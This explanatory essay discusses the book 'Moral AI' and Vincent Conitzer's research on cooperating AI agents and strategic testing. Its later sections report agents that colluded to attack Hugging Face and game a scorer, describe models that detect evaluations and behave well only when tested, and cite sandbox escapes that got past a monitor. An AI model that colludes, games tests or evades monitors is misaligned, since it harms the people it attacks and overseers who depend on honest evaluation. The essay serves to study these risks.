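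Sinnott-Armstrong himself believes in something like one true ethics. He told Sergay that a single morality applies to all humans, but that communities fill in its general principles differently, for instance in what they count as an adequate excuse for causing a death. Someone who rejects that belief could still use the method.

### Which dangers a moral model can reach

The kidney program is meant to correct ordinary errors, such as those made by a tired surgeon or a hurried committee. It might even reduce overtrust, because its main use is to show a committee which cases deserve more discussion. Sinnott-Armstrong imagined a committee that had one hour for ten cases and spent it on the two where it disagreed with the computer. But the committee would then skip any case where it and the computer had made the same mistake.

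Such a program can do little on its own against misuse. A fraudster will not choose software that objects to fraud, so developers would have to build the moral limits into widely used systems and stop users from removing them. Schaich Borg's idea of a "moral GPS" gives users more control. They would train and correct a model of their own morality while calm, and consult it when tired or upset. It might teach them a lot about themselves, but it could also confirm a user's cruel convictions.

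The kidney research is further from preventing loss of control, because it deals only with predicting moral judgments, and as the chess argument showed, predicting them is different from acting on them. Sinnott-Armstrong thought uses in cars and weapons were decades away because a car or weapon has to work out everyone's morally relevant features from cameras and other sensors in a split second, rather than being given a list. Schaich Borg tells audiences that technical tools alone are not enough to ensure that people use AI ethically.

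### Changing how people make AI

Chapter 7 begins with a gap between the written principles for moral AI and the AI that companies build. Szczęch lists the book's explanations for this gap. The principles are not legally binding. Developers have had no training in decisions with moral and social consequences, and the available tools don't account for poor communication between developers and users or for the pressure of time and money. Companies want a product that will soon be profitable, and after launch they extend it instead of fixing its ethical problems. There is also no generally accepted measure of a product's moral impact.

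The authors make five calls to action: scale up the tools for building moral AI, spread good practice, train the people who build AI, involve the people it affects, and adopt public policy. The training would cover designers, product managers, marketers and executives as well as engineers, and would draw on behavioural ethics, the study of why people fall short of their own standards. The authors also want to change the start-up habit of failing fast and often, which is a reasonable way to learn when an app crashes but not when the failure hurts people who never agreed to the experiment.

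These are sensible answers to many of the everyday harms in chapter 2. A trained team that talked to patients would have been more likely to catch the racial bias in the medical software described in the book's introduction. Such a team might also design a product so that users check its advice.

The race between developers is a harder problem. According to Ethics Unwrapped's account of pages 45, 161 and 234, the authors observe that scientists want the thrill and rewards of discovery, companies want profits, and states, especially the United States and China, believe they must not lose. Suppose two companies each need three more months to test a new model. Neither falls behind if both take the time, but if only one does, its rival reaches the market three months earlier. Both may prefer that everyone tests, yet each has a reason to hurry unless it trusts the other. Better tools could shorten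 the testing, and trained staff might refuse to skip it, but neither change removes the reason to hurry. Of the five changes the book calls for, only public policy can bind every competitor at once.

The European Union now has a policy of this kind in its AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum fine would be €3 billion. A company that expected to earn far more by being first might accept the fine, but losing European customers would be harder to accept. Because the rules also apply to rivals, a provider that tests carefully has less to fear from a rival that would prefer not to.

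Regulating sales may come too late to prevent a loss of control, which could begin while a company is still testing a model. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, so a company could argue that the Commission has no authority over its internal tests. If that argument succeeded, the Commission could keep a dangerous product off the European market but would have much less power over the laboratory where the danger first appears. The Commission also cannot order the American or Chinese government to slow down. Even a rule that bound everyone would only delay the problem, because somebody would still have to find out how to keep a very capable system under control.

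Sinnott-Armstrong, Schaich Borg and Conitzer warn in their conclusion that human moral judgment is unreliable, especially about a technology that develops quickly and makes its creators rich. But they say people can still shape AI through research, regulation and education. On page 236 they describe humans as "both the directors and the protagonists", with AI as a passenger "for now". People make every decision in the AI race, but no single company or government sets its pace, so the result can be one that few people wanted. They also don't say how long "for now" will last. Sinnott-Armstrong expected moral AI to need decades before it could handle anything much harder than kidney allocation. If AI stops being a passenger sooner than that, safety will have to depend mostly on public policy.

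## Conitzer's work on AI agents that interact and on how to test them

Much of Conitzer's own research concerns AI systems that interact with one another, perhaps with nobody able to overrule them, whereas the kidney program would advise people who can overrule it. In an undated statement published by the Future of Life Institute under the title *Vincent Conitzer*, he explains why he cares about AI existential safety. He argues that AI controls a growing part of the world, so AI systems will increasingly interact with little or no human mediation. If each one stubbornly pursues its own objectives, he writes, the outcome may be "far worse for every party" than if they had cooperated.

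This worry differs from the one about HAL because two systems that faithfully serve their owners can together do the damage, even if neither can outwit humanity or has a bad goal. The statement doesn't explain how such a failure would become existential. Most would not, though it is easier to imagine if the agents control weapons.

Conitzer had told Sergay that runaway superintelligence was not the focus of the group's research, but by 2023 he was willing to warn publicly about extreme risks. That year he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A copy of the signatory list in the newsletter Machine Learning Times also has his name under the 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then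 OpenAI's newest model. The signatures don't commit him to a probability or show what his co-authors thought. But someone who thought the danger too remote to worry about would be unlikely to sign. The book that came out the next year was calmer in tone than either text.

Conitzer develops this worry in the slides of his *Moral AI* talk, from 2024 or later, where he distinguishes today's systems, systems that are "likely-on-our-doorstep", and superintelligence. For superintelligence he uses two standard illustrations: a factory AI that pursues paperclips at the expense of everything else, and King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. He thinks many proposed solutions look problematic, including giving the system no physical machinery, telling it to minimise human suffering, and telling it to learn what humans really want. His doubt about the last one is awkward for the book, since idealised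 moral judgment is also an attempt to find out what people really want. He gives no reasons in the slides, but an obvious one is that a system could learn what people want and still pursue something else. He also asks whether all developers would stick to a solution if they had one. His safety concerns about today's AI include interactions between AI systems, people losing their skills, and people exhausting themselves by supervising machines.

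### Why sensible agents can do badly together

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the simplest case Conitzer mentions. Suppose two companies' AI agents share an overloaded computer network. Each can hold back (cooperate) or grab all the capacity it can (defect). The table shows invented profits, with agent A's listed first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

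If B cooperates, A earns 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A earns 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. So A does better by defecting no matter what B does, and the same is true of B. Both defect and earn 1 each, although they could have earned 3 each by cooperating. Making the agents cleverer doesn't help, because neither has made a mistake.

The gap is larger in the Traveler's Dilemma, another of his examples. An airline has lost two travellers' identical vases and asks each owner to name a value from $2 to $100. It pays both the lower figure, adding $2 for the owner who named it and subtracting $2 for the other. If both say $100, both get $100. But an owner who says $99 when the other says $100 gets $101. The best reply to $99 is $98, and the same reasoning leads down to $2.

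Conitzer directs the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University, which is trying to develop a game theory suited to advanced, autonomous AI agents, with a focus on cooperation. He argues that researchers usually model AI agents on people and overlook how much designers can make them differ from people. The lab studies how to design an agent's preferences, beliefs and identity, how several agents learn together, and what happens when agents can read each other's code. It also studies self-locating beliefs, an agent's beliefs about where and when it is, or which of several copies it is. Conitzer says that many of researchers' own intuitions about decisions and beliefs start to fail under this approach. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) treated the dangers of interactions between AI agents as a subject in its own right, and Conitzer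 was one of its more than forty co-authors.

### Agents that read each other's code

Now suppose each company submits a program that can read the other program's code before it moves. One such program cooperates if the other's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both companies submit it, both earn 3. If one company switches to any other program, its opponent's program defects and the company that switched earns at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) calls such a pair of programs a program equilibrium, a concept from the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz.

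The test for identical text is brittle, since one extra space would make two cooperative programs defect. An agent could instead simulate the other and copy what it does, but if both do this, each simulates the other simulating it, without end. Caspar Oesterheld, who often works with Conitzer, found a solution, and *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) develops it. Each program has a small chance, say 5 per cent, of cooperating without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its move. The chain of simulations then ends after about 20 levels on average, in a cooperative move that every program above it copies. Against such a program, one that always defects would earn 5 one time in twenty and 1 the rest of the time, for an average of 1.2, compared with 3 for cooperating.

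Readable code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* observes that any stable pair of moves in the original game stays stable when programs play those moves, so two programs that always defect are an equilibrium too. The results can be hard to foresee. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) describes designs that one would expect to defect against each other but that cooperate, even though each can fully see how the other works. In practice, agents rarely see that much. Companies keep their best models secret, and seeing the billions of numbers inside a language model would not be enough to tell what it is about to do.

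Similarity might partly replace inspection. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), Conitzer, Akash Kundu, Emanuel Tewolde and colleagues find that signals of similarity can lead language models to cooperate. The network example suggests why. Let *p* be the probability that the other agent makes the same choice. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about the other's expects 3*p* from cooperating and *p* + 5(1 − *p*) from defecting. Cooperating is therefore better once *p* exceeds 5/7, or about 71 per cent. The usual objection is that one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's, so defecting still gives a higher payoff whatever the other agent does. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026), Perrault and Wilder note that the main decision theories differ on exactly when an agent should cooperate with its own copy.

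### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In the story behind the Prisoner's Dilemma, two suspects cooperate by refusing to confess. This is good for them but bad for the prosecutor, whose interests are not included in the payoff table.

Something similar happened on a large scale in July 2026. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR, an independent evaluator, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although they recognised that this was outside their assigned tasks. Many had been given tasks that were unintentionally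 impossible, and were looking for ways to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

The agents cooperated very well. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the "collective", and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and their data missed a small part of the activity, so some of the counts are estimates, but the broad outcome is clear enough. The communication that lets two agents share a network fairly can also help 700 agents break into someone else's, so cooperation between AI agents is good for people only if the agents' goals take people's interests into account.

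It would help to know why the agents cooperated. Perrault and Wilder point out that an agent that cares about its group for its own sake should keep helping a copy even when their rewards conflict, whereas an agent that helps because copies share its goals should stop. The public evidence from Hugging Face doesn't show which motive the agents had. Perrault and Wilder propose experiments that could, such as varying whether the agent being helped will find out who helped it. If the help then changes, at least part of the motive was the hope of something in return. In their own simulated setting, agents pay 10 credits of upkeep each round and face shutdown if their balance falls below zero. One agent starts with 9 credits and another with 20. Different models cooperated for substantively different reasons, though reframing the task could change a model's behaviour dramatically.

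The answer also matters for supervision. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that developers typically use one frontier AI agent to monitor another. If similarity encourages models to cooperate, a monitor built from the same model as the agent it watches may be too lenient.

### When more tests do not help

Sinnott-Armstrong had expected people to catch a drifting machine by testing it and correcting it. The OpenAI agents were being tested, and they put much of their effort into working out how to beat the test. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), with Conitzer as corresponding author, had warned about this general problem a year earlier. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, they argue that tests will stop being informative if their designers ignore evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition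 that it is or may be under test. A model need not be conscious or have real desires to behave differently when tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. In an experiment with digital organisms, researchers tried to select against fast replication, and the organisms evolved to replicate slowly only during the checks.

Their main example is an AI coding assistant. A company runs it on 1,000 tests and, if it passes all of them, uses it 10,000 times. On each input the assistant either writes secure code or defects by planting a vulnerability. The company initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it would prefer to plant vulnerabilities once it is in use.

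If a misaligned assistant defected at random 1 per cent of the time, it would pass all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰. After a clean result, the odds that the assistant was misaligned would be less than 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant can always tell a test from real use, it behaves perfectly in every test and defects afterwards. A clean result then gives no evidence either way, and the company should still put the chance of misalignment at 50 per cent.

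In the hopeful case, the assistant cannot tell the two apart and has to choose one probability of defecting, *p*, for every input. If it gains only from vulnerabilities planted in real use, it chooses *p* to maximise

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000*p*

The first factor is the assistant's chance of passing every test, and the second is the number of vulnerabilities it then plants. Its best choice is *p* = 1/1,001. It then passes about 37 per cent of the time and, if it passes, plants about 10 vulnerabilities. The tests still help, because they usually catch a misaligned assistant and limit the damage done by one that passes. But a clean result lowers the company's estimate that the assistant is misaligned only from 50 to about 27 per cent, far above 1 in 20,000. With 10,000 tests, the assistant would defect a tenth as often and still pass about 37 per cent of the time, so the extra tests would reduce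 the damage without catching more misaligned assistants.

The hardest case lies in between, where the assistant occasionally sees a sure sign that it is in real use. Suppose one real input in a hundred contains such a sign and no test input does. The assistant's best plan is then to behave perfectly until it sees the sign. It passes every test, however many there are, and plants about 100 vulnerabilities. Kovařík and colleagues add that an evaluator can also miss harm that looks like an honest mistake. They describe their models as simplified illustrations and warn against reading the numbers as facts about real systems.

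In the paper, Conitzer and his co-authors also answer the view, which they attribute to Andrew Ng, that people should set aside worries about scheming AI until there is more evidence that the problem is near. They reply that scheming might go undetected when it first occurs and that solutions may take time, so some research beforehand is prudent. This is a firmer answer to Ng, whose remark about Mars appears in the book, than the book's reviewers report finding in chapter 2. Others object that testing will fail against superintelligence anyway and create a false sense of safety, but Conitzer and his co-authors reply that the evidence for this is far from conclusive.

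Sinnott-Armstrong's assurance still holds for the kidney model, which cannot detect whether a question comes from a researcher or a hospital, but it is less secure for frontier models. In one AISI test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs, according to the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). In a separate experiment, AISI asked models to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of its runs, so it escaped undetected in roughly 16 per cent of all its runs there. This pre-release version ran without its safeguards. The monitor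 caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would, and cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic asks its models to do this. Yet by Anthropic's measure, awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. The company says little about how much behaviour changed, or in which direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) offers one measurement, described as very tentative, from a couple of days' work. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs on one task, but in only 7 per cent with an added line stating that the environment measured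 agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it.

The 96 per cent figure is harder to interpret, because it covers only tests. If Mythos 5.2 suspects a test just as often during ordinary work, its suspicion doesn't help it tell the two apart, and the situation is close to the hopeful case in Conitzer's model. If it suspects a test much less often during ordinary work, even a very long run of clean tests could be weak evidence of how it behaves there.
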